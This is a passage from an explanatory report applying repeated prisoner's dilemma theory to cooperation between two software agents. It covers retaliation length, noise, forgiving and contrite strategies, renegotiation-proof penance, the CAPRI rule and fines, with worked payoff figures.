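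An agent gains 2 points by defecting during cooperation or by skipping the disruption, but in either case it gets −3 in the next round instead of 3. Neither deviation is profitable if 2 ≤ 6δ, so the plan works for any δ of at least one third, while grim trigger needs at least one half. The agents accept a round at −3 because cooperation follows it and refusing only postpones that cooperation. Economists call this a stick and carrot structure. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) find that penal codes of this form suffice for a broad class of games in which the players can also pay each other.

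Under this plan, each agent loses 6 points from a false alarm, compared with 4 from two rounds of mutual defection. This punishment is much harsher than necessary for patient agents, so they would do better with a milder one. Severe punishment is most useful to agents too impatient for mild punishments to work.

In the prisoner's dilemma without disruption, Abreu's method does not extend the range of discount factors at which cooperation is possible, because grim trigger already holds a defector to its guaranteed minimum payoff of 1 per round.

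Abreu also proved that there is no need, in his words, to "make the punishment fit the crime." A simple equilibrium, with one punishment for each player, used after any deviation by that player, can sustain every outcome that any other equilibrium can. An agreement between two agents therefore needs only three plans, one for normal play, one for punishing A and one for punishing B. This makes it easy to write down and for both programs to check.

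The result assumes that players move simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2017), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give examples of sequential games where the result fails and the response has to depend on how a player deviated, as well as on who did. This could matter for AI agents, since many real exchanges are sequential. If B sees the file before releasing its computing time, it can react within the same round, and what it is willing to do then may depend on whether the file is late, incomplete or missing.

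### Limited retaliation when the last round is known

Some agreements between agents will have a fixed end, such as a contract for twenty deliveries. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in any exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) examines how much retaliation is reasonable when agents are willing to ignore small gains.

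Under their limited retaliation strategy, the agents cooperate until one of them defects. Both then defect for a set number of rounds and resume cooperation. After a second defection, by either agent, they defect until the end. The length of the retaliation has to satisfy two rules:

1. When the retaliation ends, the injured agent must do at least as well by cooperating for the rest of the game as by defecting at once.
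2. Over the defection and the retaliation together, the defector must get no more than it would have got from cooperating throughout.

The defector's rule sets a minimum length, which is the same as in the error-free calculation above. The injured agent's rule sets a maximum, because cooperation is worth resuming only if enough rounds remain. For a game of 20 rounds and a first defection in round t, the length m must satisfy

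M − 1 ≤ m ≤ 20 − t − M,

where M is the logarithm to base δ of (R − T(1 − δ) − δP)/(R − P). With the running payoffs and δ = 0.9 for both agents, the fraction is 0.8 and M is about 2.12.

| Round of first defection | Admissible length of retaliation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 16 rounds |
| 5 | 2 to 12 |
| 10 | 2 to 7 |
| 14 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 16 or later | None |

After a defection in round 16, for example, two rounds of retaliation would leave only rounds 19 and 20. Counted from round 19, the injured agent would get 5.7 points from cooperating in both rounds and 5.9 from defecting in both, so it would not resume cooperation. Under the strategy, both agents therefore defect until the end. The prospect of this is still a strong deterrent in round 16, when four rounds of trade remain.

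The two agents may need different retaliation schedules. The minimum length depends on the defector's temptation and patience, and the maximum on those of the injured agent. In one of Parilina and colleagues' examples, mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 3, and defecting against a cooperator pays 15. One round of retaliation deters a patient player with a discount factor of 0.9, but it takes three to deter an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.45. If the temptation payoff is 16 and the discount factor is 0.47, it takes five. An agreement that sets the same short retaliation for everyone may deter only the patient side.

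This strategy is an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a stated amount, ε, by departing from it. In the 20-round example, either agent can gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, when nobody can respond. Discounted to round 1, that gain is worth only 0.27, about 1 per cent of the value of cooperating throughout. Many people would ignore so small a gain, but a program that maximises its payoff exactly would take it, and cooperation would again unravel from the last round backwards. The strategy therefore suits agents whose designers have told them to ignore gains below some threshold.

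The model also leaves out errors. If each agent errs in 5 per cent of its moves, twenty rounds of intended cooperation contain two accidental defections on average, and the second ends cooperation for good. Agents in a noisy setting would need a more lenient rule for repeat defections.

### Harsh rules among defectors, milder ones among cooperators

The best length of retaliation also depends on the other agents in the market. Mueller (1987), in *Optimal Retaliation for Optimal Cooperation*, modelled a large population in which strategies for the noisy prisoner's dilemma compete. Grim trigger was the best strategy for establishing cooperation among non-cooperators, while a more or less restrained version of tit for tat was best for maintaining it. How restrained that version could be depended on the safety margin the population needed in case defectors came back.

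One likely reason is that errors have different effects in the two settings. Constant defectors occasionally cooperate by accident. A tit-for-tat agent responds by cooperating and is exploited again, while a grim-trigger agent keeps defecting. Among cooperators, the typical accident is a defection, and a grim-trigger agent responds by permanently defecting against an otherwise cooperative partner. At a 5 per cent error rate, two grim-trigger agents cooperate for about ten rounds on average before one of them errs.

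Mueller also found that cooperating with unconditional cooperators destroys the social order. Defectors can exploit such agents indefinitely, so defectors can return to a population that lets unconditional cooperators multiply. His result therefore supports restraint only as long as enough agents still retaliate.

Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies the size of the punishment in a similar population, where tit for tat competes with constant defection. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above a tipping point, and defection takes over if it is below. Harsher punishment aimed at defectors lowers the tipping point, but with sharply diminishing returns.

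With the running payoffs, δ = 0.6 and no errors, the tipping point is 50 per cent. Also fining a defector 1 point when it defects on a cooperator lowers the tipping point to 33 per cent. A fine of 2 points lowers it to 25 per cent, 3 points to 20 per cent and 8 points to 10 per cent. Mild fines therefore produce most of the reduction, and heavier ones are useful mainly when cooperators are very rare.

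### Proportion and fixed measures

Most legal systems punish serious offences more heavily, although Abreu's result suggests that one punishment can serve for every offence. The usual argument for varying the punishment is marginal deterrence. If withholding one file and corrupting the whole archive bring the same response, an agent that has decided to defect may as well do the greater harm. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (2017) tests the idea on fifty years of data about American prisoners. As the theory predicts, sentences were longer in states with higher maximum penalties and shorter where monitoring cost more. Steeper sanctions were also associated with less severe crimes. This evidence is about human offenders, but the argument applies to any agent that compares the consequences of its options.

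The two views address different questions. Abreu asks which patterns of cooperation a threat can sustain, and if the threat deters even the most tempting deviation, nobody deviates and grading punishments by offence makes no difference. But when accidents happen or some agents defect anyway, agents have to carry out the punishments, and a single punishment large enough for the worst offence wastes value on every small one. If A's file arrives an hour late and the delay saves A only 0.2 points, a loss of about 0.22 points in the next round is enough to deter it at δ = 0.9.

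Proportional responses are difficult too, because the two sides have to agree on what is proportional. If they disagree, retaliation can escalate even when neither agent is vindictive. Suppose each agent values its own losses 20% more than the other agent does, and each inflicts as much harm as it believes it suffered. Every reply is then 1.2 times as harmful as the one before, and the tenth does about six times the original harm.

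Fon and Parisi, in *Revenge and Retaliation*, compare two historical ways of containing such feuds. Under proportional retribution, victims choose how harshly to retaliate, and if they retaliate too harshly, the original aggressor may retaliate for the excess. Under a fixed measure such as "an eye for an eye", victims may do as much harm as they suffered and no more. In the model, two parties of unequal strength each gain from attacking the other, and the harm to the victim grows with the square of the attack.

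Suppose a full attack lowers its victim's payoff by 100 and raises a stronger attacker's payoff by 80 or a weaker attacker's by 60. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Rule | Stronger party | Weaker party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on retaliation | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| Proportional, with later correction | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Fixed measure, stronger party attacks first | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Fixed measure, weaker party attacks first | 15 | 9 | 24 |

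Both rules are far better than unlimited revenge, because an attacker knows the harm it does will come back to it and so attacks less. They produce the same total, slightly below the best possible 25, and differ only in who gains. The stronger party in effect sets the level of violence under proportional retribution, even if the other side attacked first, while the first attacker sets it under the fixed measure, since the victim can only match the attack.

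Fon and Parisi therefore suspect that societies moved to fixed measures more to protect weaker parties than to raise the total. They add that proportional retribution can escalate when the parties disagree about what is fair, and that a fixed cap prevents this. Their model covers a single exchange of attacks between parties that benefit from hitting back. It does not include a return to cooperation, so it supports a cap on retaliation but does not show how high it should be.

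Another advantage of a fixed measure for AI agents is that both programs can verify it. Fon and Parisi's rules count objective harm and ignore how much each victim minds it. A and B could likewise agree to count missing files, regardless of what each file was worth to B, so neither would have to trust the other's account of its losses.

But matching the offence exactly may not deter. At δ = 0.9, A gains 2 points by defecting and loses only 1.8 in present value from a single round of mutual defection. The expected loss is even smaller if some defections go unnoticed. Fon and Parisi suggest that such failures of enforcement may explain why people want more than equal revenge. The agents can correct for this by setting a higher ratio of retaliation to offence in advance. Two rounds of mutual defection after any observed defection would cap the response and still deter at δ = 0.9 with 5 per cent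 errors.

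## Returning to cooperation after a mistake

If A and B agree beforehand to defect for two rounds after a mistake, and count the rounds the same way, they will return to cooperation at the same time. Agents without such an agreement may follow a simple rule that bases each move on the previous round. Some of these rules restore cooperation within two or three rounds of an accidental defection, but tit for tat, the best known, can lead to repeated retaliation.

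### How one error becomes a feud

Suppose that A and B both play tit for tat, and that A's job crashes on day forty-one.

| Day | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 42 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 43 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 44 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

On day forty-two, A cooperates and B defects, because each copies the other's previous move. They swap moves every day after that until another error interrupts the pattern, and each averages 2.5 points a round in the meantime.

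The next error may end the feud or make it worse. On day forty-four, A is due to cooperate and B to defect. If B releases the computing time by accident, both have cooperated and will do so again on day forty-five. If A's delivery fails instead, both have defected, and they keep defecting at 1 point each until an accidental cooperation restarts the alternation. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Half of all moves are cooperative, and each agent averages (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as if both agents chose their moves by tossing coins.

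The error rate affects only how fast the pair approaches this long-run average. If each move goes wrong with probability e, the share of cooperative moves in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t. At a 1 per cent error rate, that is 83 per cent in round 20 and 57 per cent in round 100. At 5 per cent, it is already 56 per cent in round 20. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. Errors do less damage when the early rounds count most. With a 5 per cent error rate and δ at 0.9, two tit-for-tat agents still average 2.65 points a round.

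Perception errors start the same feud. If B's log wrongly shows a missing file, B withholds the computing time the next day, A retaliates the day after, and they keep retaliating in turn. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that noise also reduced human players' cooperation with a partner that played tit for tat.

### Overlooking some defections at random

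Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. **Generous tit for tat** always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. Researchers call q the forgiveness rate, although in this report's terms, overlooking a first defection is leniency.

In a feud, each agent has a probability q of letting a defection pass whenever its turn to retaliate comes. If q is one third, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before the feud ends.

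If the rate is too high, agents do better by defecting. When agents are very patient and errors are rare, two kinds of exploitation limit how high the rate can be.

1. A partner can defect once and then cooperate. It gains T − R in the first round. In the second it loses R − S if the generous agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The defection does not pay as long as q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
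2. A partner can defect in every round. It then averages qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R as long as q is at most (R − P)/(T − P).

The highest safe rate is therefore

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the running payoffs, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the safe rate is 1/3.

At this rate and with 5 per cent errors, an agent cooperates 95 per cent of the time after seeing cooperation and 35 per cent of the time after seeing a defection. The long-run share of cooperative moves, c, therefore satisfies c = 0.95c + 0.35(1 − c), which gives 87.5 per cent. Each agent earns 2.86 points a round, compared with 2.25 under tit for tat and 2.95 if both always meant to cooperate.

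A more generous agent would recover faster from accidents but lose much more to a partner that exploits it. If B overlooked half of all defections, A could defect every second day and average 3.25 points while B averaged 2. If B overlooked two thirds, A could defect every day and average 3.67, leaving B with 0.33.

Overlooking even one third of defections is too generous for less patient agents. At δ = 0.9 with 5 per cent errors, the safe rate falls to about 21 per cent, and long-run cooperation falls to 83 per cent. B's choice of which defections to overlook also has to be unpredictable. If A could work it out from B's code, A could defect on exactly those days.

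In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) repeated an evolutionary contest devised by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. It began with 121 rules that differed in how often they cooperated after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. Each rule's share of the population then grew or shrank with its score. Near-constant defectors led at first, but a slightly imperfect tit for tat had effectively eliminated them by the 250th generation. It was then replaced by a rule that overlooked 10 per cent of defections, followed by rules that overlooked 20 and finally 30 per cent.

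This path to generosity depends on an unlimited population. The rule that finally won first shrank to less than a trillionth of its original share. Grim calculated that a population would need hundreds of trillions of individuals for the rule to survive such a decline. In a real market, the most generous agents would disappear long before conditions suited them.

Grim then placed the rules on a grid, where each player met only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them. This version favoured a forgiveness rate of two thirds, well above the safe limit, probably because copying creates clusters of similar players, so generous players mostly meet one another. An agent that trades with strangers does not have this protection.

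### Accepting one retaliation

Under **contrite tit for tat**, the agent that made the mistake is responsible for ending the feud, rather than the injured agent, as in generous tit for tat. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the rule in 1986, and Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund analysed it in detail in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997).

The rule gives each agent a standing, good or bad, which it updates after every round. Cooperating puts an agent in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless the agent was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. A contrite agent defects only when that exception applies.

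| Day | A | B | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | Bad | Good |
| 42 | Cooperates | Defects | Good | Good |
| 43 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Good | Good |

B's defection on day forty-two does not damage B's standing, because A was in bad standing at the time. A therefore has no reason to retaliate, and both cooperate on day forty-three. Each agent earns 5 points over the two days of the dispute instead of 6.

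B retaliates once whether or not A meant to defect, and A accepts the retaliation either way, so B does not have to judge A's intent. A deliberate defector gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, so without errors the rule deters defection whenever δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, it still deters defection with an error rate of 5 per cent.

Boerlijst and colleagues also report Sugden's proof that the rule is evolutionarily stable when execution errors are rare, meaning that no other rule can invade a population that follows it. In their own simulations, they started with a population of constant defectors, added random new rules over at least a million time steps, and let the successful ones spread. Contrite tit for tat or close variants of it prevailed at the end of 79 of 100 runs with T raised to 5.5, and 71 of 100 with T lowered to 3.5. These runs included only execution errors,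 so they did not test the rule's main weakness.

That weakness appears when B's log is wrong. Suppose A delivers on day forty-one but B records a defection. A is now in bad standing in B's records, so B withholds the computing time on day forty-two. A knows that it delivered, so it records this as an unprovoked defection and retaliates on day forty-three. B takes that for another unprovoked defection, and the two keep retaliating in turn, as tit-for-tat agents do.

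If perception errors are the only errors, contrite tit for tat behaves identically to tit for tat. An agent that always carries out the rule correctly is never in bad standing by its own records, so it never has reason to accept retaliation. Long-run cooperation again falls to 50 per cent.

Contrition depends more on the two agents' records agreeing than on their being correct, so a shared log would avoid this problem even if it contained mistakes. If both agents read standing from the same log and it wrongly showed a missing file, A would see that it was in bad standing and accept one undeserved retaliation. Cooperation would resume on day forty-three.

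### Win-stay, lose-shift

Under **win-stay, lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, an agent repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The agent therefore cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the last round.

| Day | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 42 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
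| 43 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |

A earned 5 points on day forty-one, so it defects again. B earned nothing, so it switches to defection. Each then earns 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair earns 7 points over the first two days, compared with 10 under contrite tit for tat, but this strategy needs no record of standing. It also restores cooperation after perception errors. If B wrongly records a defection by A, B defects the next day, one round of mutual defection follows, and both return to cooperation.

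The difficulty is deterrence. The rule answers a deliberate defection with a single round of mutual defection, so it is stable only if

δ(R − P) ≥ T − R.

With the running payoffs, this requires 2δ ≥ 2, which fails for every δ below 1. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, the rule would be stable for δ ≥ 0.75.

Constant defectors also exploit win-stay, lose-shift agents. After each round of mutual defection, a win-stay, lose-shift agent tries cooperation and gets nothing, so it averages half a point a round while the defector averages 3. Tit for tat loses only the first round against a constant defector and gets 1 point a round from then on. Boerlijst and colleagues note that win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators, since an accidental defection against one earns 5 points and the agent repeats it. This helps prevent the spread of unconditional cooperators that Mueller warned against.

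### Comparing the rules

The table shows long-run results when both agents follow the same rule and each error type occurs at a rate of 5 per cent. Generous tit for tat has a forgiveness rate of one third.

| Rule | Cooperation, execution errors | Points a round, execution errors | Cooperation, perception errors | Points a round, perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 2.25 |
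| Generous tit for tat | 87.5% | 2.86 | 92% | 2.91 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 91% | 2.90 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86% | 2.78 | 86% | 2.78 |
| Always cooperate | 95% | 2.95 | 100% | 3.00 |

Contrite tit for tat is the best of the three remedies if A and B can be sure their records agree. It is the only one that deters deliberate defection at δ = 0.9 with these settings. Generous tit for tat is safer when the records may differ, though its forgiveness rate would have to be lower than in the table. Boerlijst and colleagues describe another rule, Prudent Pavlov, which replaces standing with a simpler internal record. They show that it is evolutionarily stable and copes with both kinds of error.

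These results also depend on simultaneous moves, which many real exchanges lack. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, compares the usual game with one in which the players take turns. When they take turns, an accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players leads to continuous mutual defection, which is worse than alternating between cooperation and defection. Two win-stay, lose-shift players repeat a six-move cycle with only two cooperative moves.

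Firm But Fair, a rule that defects only after its own cooperation has met with defection, restores cooperation after a mistake in the turn-taking game. Suppose A and B both follow it and B defects by accident. A retaliates on its next turn, B then cooperates, and A does the same. Contrite tit for tat produces the same moves, because B's accident puts B in bad standing and A's retaliation leaves A in good standing. But in the simultaneous game, two Firm But Fair players alternate defections after an accident, as tit-for-tat players do. A and B therefore have to know whether they move in turn or simultaneously before they choose a rule.

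### When the partner follows another rule

An agent cannot count on meeting copies of itself. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis to compare the three remedies when players make errors in carrying out their moves. They concluded that generous tit for tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise. If they have, contrite tit for tat is even better, because it restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They found win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

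Contrition repairs only the contrite agent's own mistakes. When B plays contrite tit for tat, A plays ordinary tit for tat, and B defects by accident, A retaliates once, B accepts it, and the dispute ends. But if A defects by accident, B retaliates and A copies the retaliation, because ordinary tit for tat does not distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. B then treats A's move as a new offence, and the feud continues. Generosity can end a feud whichever side began it, so it is more useful with partners whose designers did not plan for errors.

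*Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, a student project by Gevers at Delft University of Technology, reached compatible results in a different setting. Its simulated agents move around a grid, live on the payoffs from their games, and die when their energy runs out. Harsher conditions, such as needing more energy to survive, favoured greater generosity. Contrite behaviour did best when errors were frequent or the population contained more potential defectors.

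Axelrod's second tournament pitted tit for tat against many strategies that had not adapted to noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running again and replayed the contest 25,000 times. Without errors, tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the replays. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, it fell to 28th of 63, and the strategy that had come 47th in 1980 won. Average cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 per cent.

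A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original contest, also finished well ahead of tit for tat in the noisy version. It behaves much like tit for tat, but has routines for escaping from alternating retaliation and from mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner seems to be playing randomly or defecting most of the time, and defects if so. These routines had made little difference in the original contest, where most partners were cooperative and moves were always carried out as intended.

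The winner of the noisy contest cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, slightly less than the average, while tit for tat cooperated in 70 per cent. Knight and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that cooperating a little less than the other players is a good predictor of success under noise. This fits poorly with advice to be generous, but the mix of opponents may explain it, since a field with many weak programs rewards players that take advantage of them. Knight and colleagues also caution that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added ways to correct errors if the rules had included noise.

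### How people respond to errors

Fudenberg and colleagues studied what people do when they know that errors occur. Participants played anonymously by computer for money. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the condition. The error rate was 1/8 in the main conditions, and the experimenters also ran games with the 8-point benefit at error rates of 1/16 and 0.

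Where the payoffs supported cooperation, participants in the noisy games cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection. In comparable games without noise, including those of two earlier experiments, the figure was 13 to 42 per cent. Many participants said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to chance.

The conditions with the 8-point benefit show how behavior changed with the error rate. The last row covers cases in which a player started by cooperating, met a defection, and then defected.

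| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after the player had defected | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Participants were more lenient and forgiving when errors could occur than when they could not, but this effect was strongest at 1/16, the lower of the two error rates. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. Overall cooperation at that rate was no lower than without errors.

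The experimenters then estimated which of 20 rules best matched each group's play. Where cooperation was an equilibrium and the error rate was 1/8, tit for tat accounted for only 6 to 9 per cent of participants, and the most common cooperative rules were lenient. Win-stay, lose-shift did not appear in any of the main conditions, even though it was an equilibrium with the 8-point benefit. The list of 20 did not include contrite tit for tat. A separate check suggested that most of the leniency came from rules with a longer memory rather than from overlooking defections at random, as generous tit for tat does.

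Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each rule against the estimated mix of players to find which scored highest. The figures are expected points for a whole game.

| Benefit to the partner | Best rule in use | Its points | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always defect | 3.73 | 2.40 | 0.72 | 3.73 |
| 4 | Defect forever after two consecutive rounds with a defection | 9.03 | 8.71 | 6.34 | 8.53 |
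| 5 | Defect twice after two defections in a row | 14.72 | 14.64 | 12.05 | 11.33 |
| 8 | Tit for two tats | 29.67 | 29.01 | 25.36 | 21.04 |

Lenient rules did well in every condition that could support cooperation, and constant defection did best in the remaining one. Tit for tat scored only slightly below the best rule when the benefit was 5 or 8 points. It does poorly against itself, but most of its partners here were lenient and did not answer its retaliation with more of their own.

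Win-stay, lose-shift did badly throughout, which agrees with Wu and Axelrod's conclusion. It restores cooperation after a mistake only if the partner also defects for one round and then returns to cooperation, which hardly any of these partners did.

Some rules that nobody seemed to use would have done better than all of these. They defected in the first round and were lenient after that, relying on the partner to forgive the first defection. The best of them would have beaten the best cooperative rule by about 5 per cent at a benefit of 4 points, but by less than 1 per cent at 5 and 8. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such rules may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and that the gains were too small for people to discover in the time they had. A program that searches for the most profitable reply to its partners would not be limited by such intuitions or by lack of time,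 so the degree of leniency that was profitable among these participants may be too high among software agents.

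## Reparation by penance, payment and apology

B lost 3 points on day forty-one, when A's file did not arrive. Each agent would lose 4 points in two rounds of mutual defection. If the agents can exchange messages, A can propose that they skip the punishment and resume deliveries on day forty-two. B would gain by accepting. Economists call this renegotiation. It weakens the threat of punishment, because an agent that expects its partner to accept has little to fear from defecting.

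### Why both sides would cancel a mutual punishment

When two agents are punishing each other, neither would stop alone, but both would gain by stopping together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that agents who believe cooperation is possible would give it up because one of them once cheated, even if they had agreed beforehand to do so.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out every threat. Agents that looked only forward would ignore past defections, so A could defect every day for 5 points. In Farrell and Maskin's less extreme theory, agents can use past moves to decide which of several plans to follow next, but they will not keep to a plan when another available plan is better for both.

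An equilibrium is **weakly renegotiation-proof** if no plan it prescribes, after any history, is worse for both agents than another plan it prescribes. A punishment of two rounds of mutual defection followed by cooperation fails this test. With δ at 0.9, the punishment plan gives each agent an average of 2.62 points a round, compared with 3 under normal play. Constant defection passes because it contains only one plan. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a strong version, which also compares each plan with other equilibria that pass the weak test.

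Farrell first conjectured that constant defection was the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that could survive renegotiation. The economist van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that every cooperative outcome can survive it if the agents are patient enough. A review of the version published in 1989 calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". The solution was a punishment that the injured agent profits from carrying out.

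### One round of penance

Penance is a punishment in which the defector cooperates while the injured agent defects. Suppose A and B agree that penance lasts one round and starts again if A, the defector, refuses to cooperate.

| Day | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 42 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 43 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |

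If A now proposes to skip the punishment, B will refuse, because it would get 3 points on day forty-two instead of 5.

The moves in the table are the same as those of two contrite tit-for-tat agents after a mistake, so the penance likewise deters A if δ ≥ 2/3. After defecting, A could refuse to cooperate on day forty-two. It would then get 1 point instead of 0 that day, but it would have to do its penance on day forty-three and lose 3 points. A therefore accepts the penance if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

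Penance lowers the pair's combined score by only 1 point, since they earn 5 points together on day forty-two instead of 6. Two rounds of mutual defection would lower it by 8. Penance also lets B recover 2 of the 3 points it lost. Penance still does better when errors occur. With 5 per cent execution errors, contrite tit for tat averages 2.90 points a round, whereas no schedule of mutual defection can average more than 2.75.

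Less patient agents need more penance. At δ = 0.6, one round is too little to deter A, but two rounds are enough, and A still accepts them. At δ = 0.5, two rounds are more than A would accept. The agents could instead toss a shared coin after each round of penance to decide whether another follows. This makes A indifferent about defecting, as grim trigger does at the same δ. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with the general point that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

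Other games are less favourable. Farrell and Maskin's general condition is that there must be a punishment for each agent that leaves it with less than cooperation would, even if it cheats during the punishment, and leaves the other agent with at least as much. Two firms that collude by limiting their output can meet this condition only if each receives more than a ninth of the joint profit. If they set prices instead, each needs almost a third, because a firm being punished can slightly undercut its rival and take the whole market. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, no such punishment exists, and the players cannot improve on the one-shot outcome.

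*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the general condition by making the condition slightly stricter. The figures for A and B do not depend on that proof because they come from checking each agent's options directly.

These tests also leave the negotiation itself out of the model. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* makes it part of the game. At the end of a round, one player may be randomly selected to propose a plan for the rest of the game. Software agents need a protocol for such proposals anyway, and its designer decides who may propose and when. The designer could also leave out the option to renegotiate punishments, although the agents' operators might still renegotiate them.

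### CAPRI, a rule with built-in penance

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search for rules that repair errors without allowing exploitation. They set two main conditions. Two agents that follow the rule must cooperate almost all the time when execution errors are rare, and no partner may earn more in the long run than the agent following the rule, whatever the partner does. No deterministic rule based on only the previous round meets both conditions. Of the 65,536 deterministic rules based on the previous two rounds, eight do. Of the roughly 18 quintillion based on the previous three, about 7 trillion do.

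From these, Murase and Baek picked out **CAPRI**, which they could describe in five instructions:

1. **C**ooperate after mutual cooperation.
2. **A**ccept punishment after defecting from mutual cooperation by mistake.
3. **P**unish a partner that defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **R**ecover cooperation when either agent cooperates after a period of mutual defection.
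5. **I**n all other cases, defect.

If both agents follow CAPRI and A's job crashes, they make the same moves as in the penance table. No rule that protects an agent from exploitation could restore cooperation faster, because any such rule has to include at least one round of retaliation.

An agent needs to remember a third round because a punishment can look like a new offence. Suppose A defects in round 41, accepts B's defection as punishment in round 42, and defects again in round 43. If B remembered only the last two rounds, it would see its own defection followed by A's, as if A had punished B for a mistake. B would then cooperate, and A could defect twice for every round of penance. If B also remembers round 41, it can see that its own defection was a response to A's.

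In Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations, CAPRI outcompeted simpler rules under almost all conditions, across a wide range of population sizes, payoffs and error rates. Unlike generous tit for tat, CAPRI involves no random choices that a partner could predict and exploit. Murase and Baek recommend announcing the rule, because a partner that knows it does best by adopting it too.

The final instruction makes CAPRI vulnerable to a second error. If either agent errs during the penance or in the two rounds after it, both defect until one of them cooperates by accident. This happens in fewer than 1 per cent of recoveries when the error rate is one in a thousand. When the error rate is 5 per cent, it happens in about a quarter of recoveries, and the accidental cooperation takes roughly ten rounds to occur. Contrite tit for tat probably does better at that error rate, because its recovery can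 continue after a second error.

Murase and Baek considered only execution errors and did not discount later rounds. With discounting, CAPRI's single round of punishment can deter a deliberate defection only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3, as with any one-round penance. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI to larger groups and tests how well two, three or four players who follow it maintain full cooperation.

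### Paying a fine

If A can pay B, the agents do not have to lose a round of trade. A can pay a fine before the next round, and then both cooperate as usual. No court needs to enforce this arrangement if both agents value the relationship enough. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract.

*Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) studies repeated games in which each round has a payment stage and a play stage. It finds that, even if the players can renegotiate, it is usually enough to consider stationary contracts, whose terms stay the same from round to round. It also notes that a theory has to specify when players can renegotiate. Levin's 2003 study of employers and workers made its own assumption about this. Fong and Surti (2009), who studied prisoner's dilemmas with payments, allowed renegotiation before both stages.

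The smallest fine that deters A depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a shared log records every move but gets some of them wrong. Let h be the probability that the log shows a defection when A has defected, and f the probability that it shows one when A has cooperated. Defecting then raises the expected value of a fine F by (h − f)F. Since A pays one round later, the fine deters A if

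F ≥ (T − R) / (δ(h − f)).

If the log records 5 per cent of moves incorrectly, h is 0.95 and f is 0.05. With δ at 0.9, the fine must be at least 2/0.81, or about 2.47 points.

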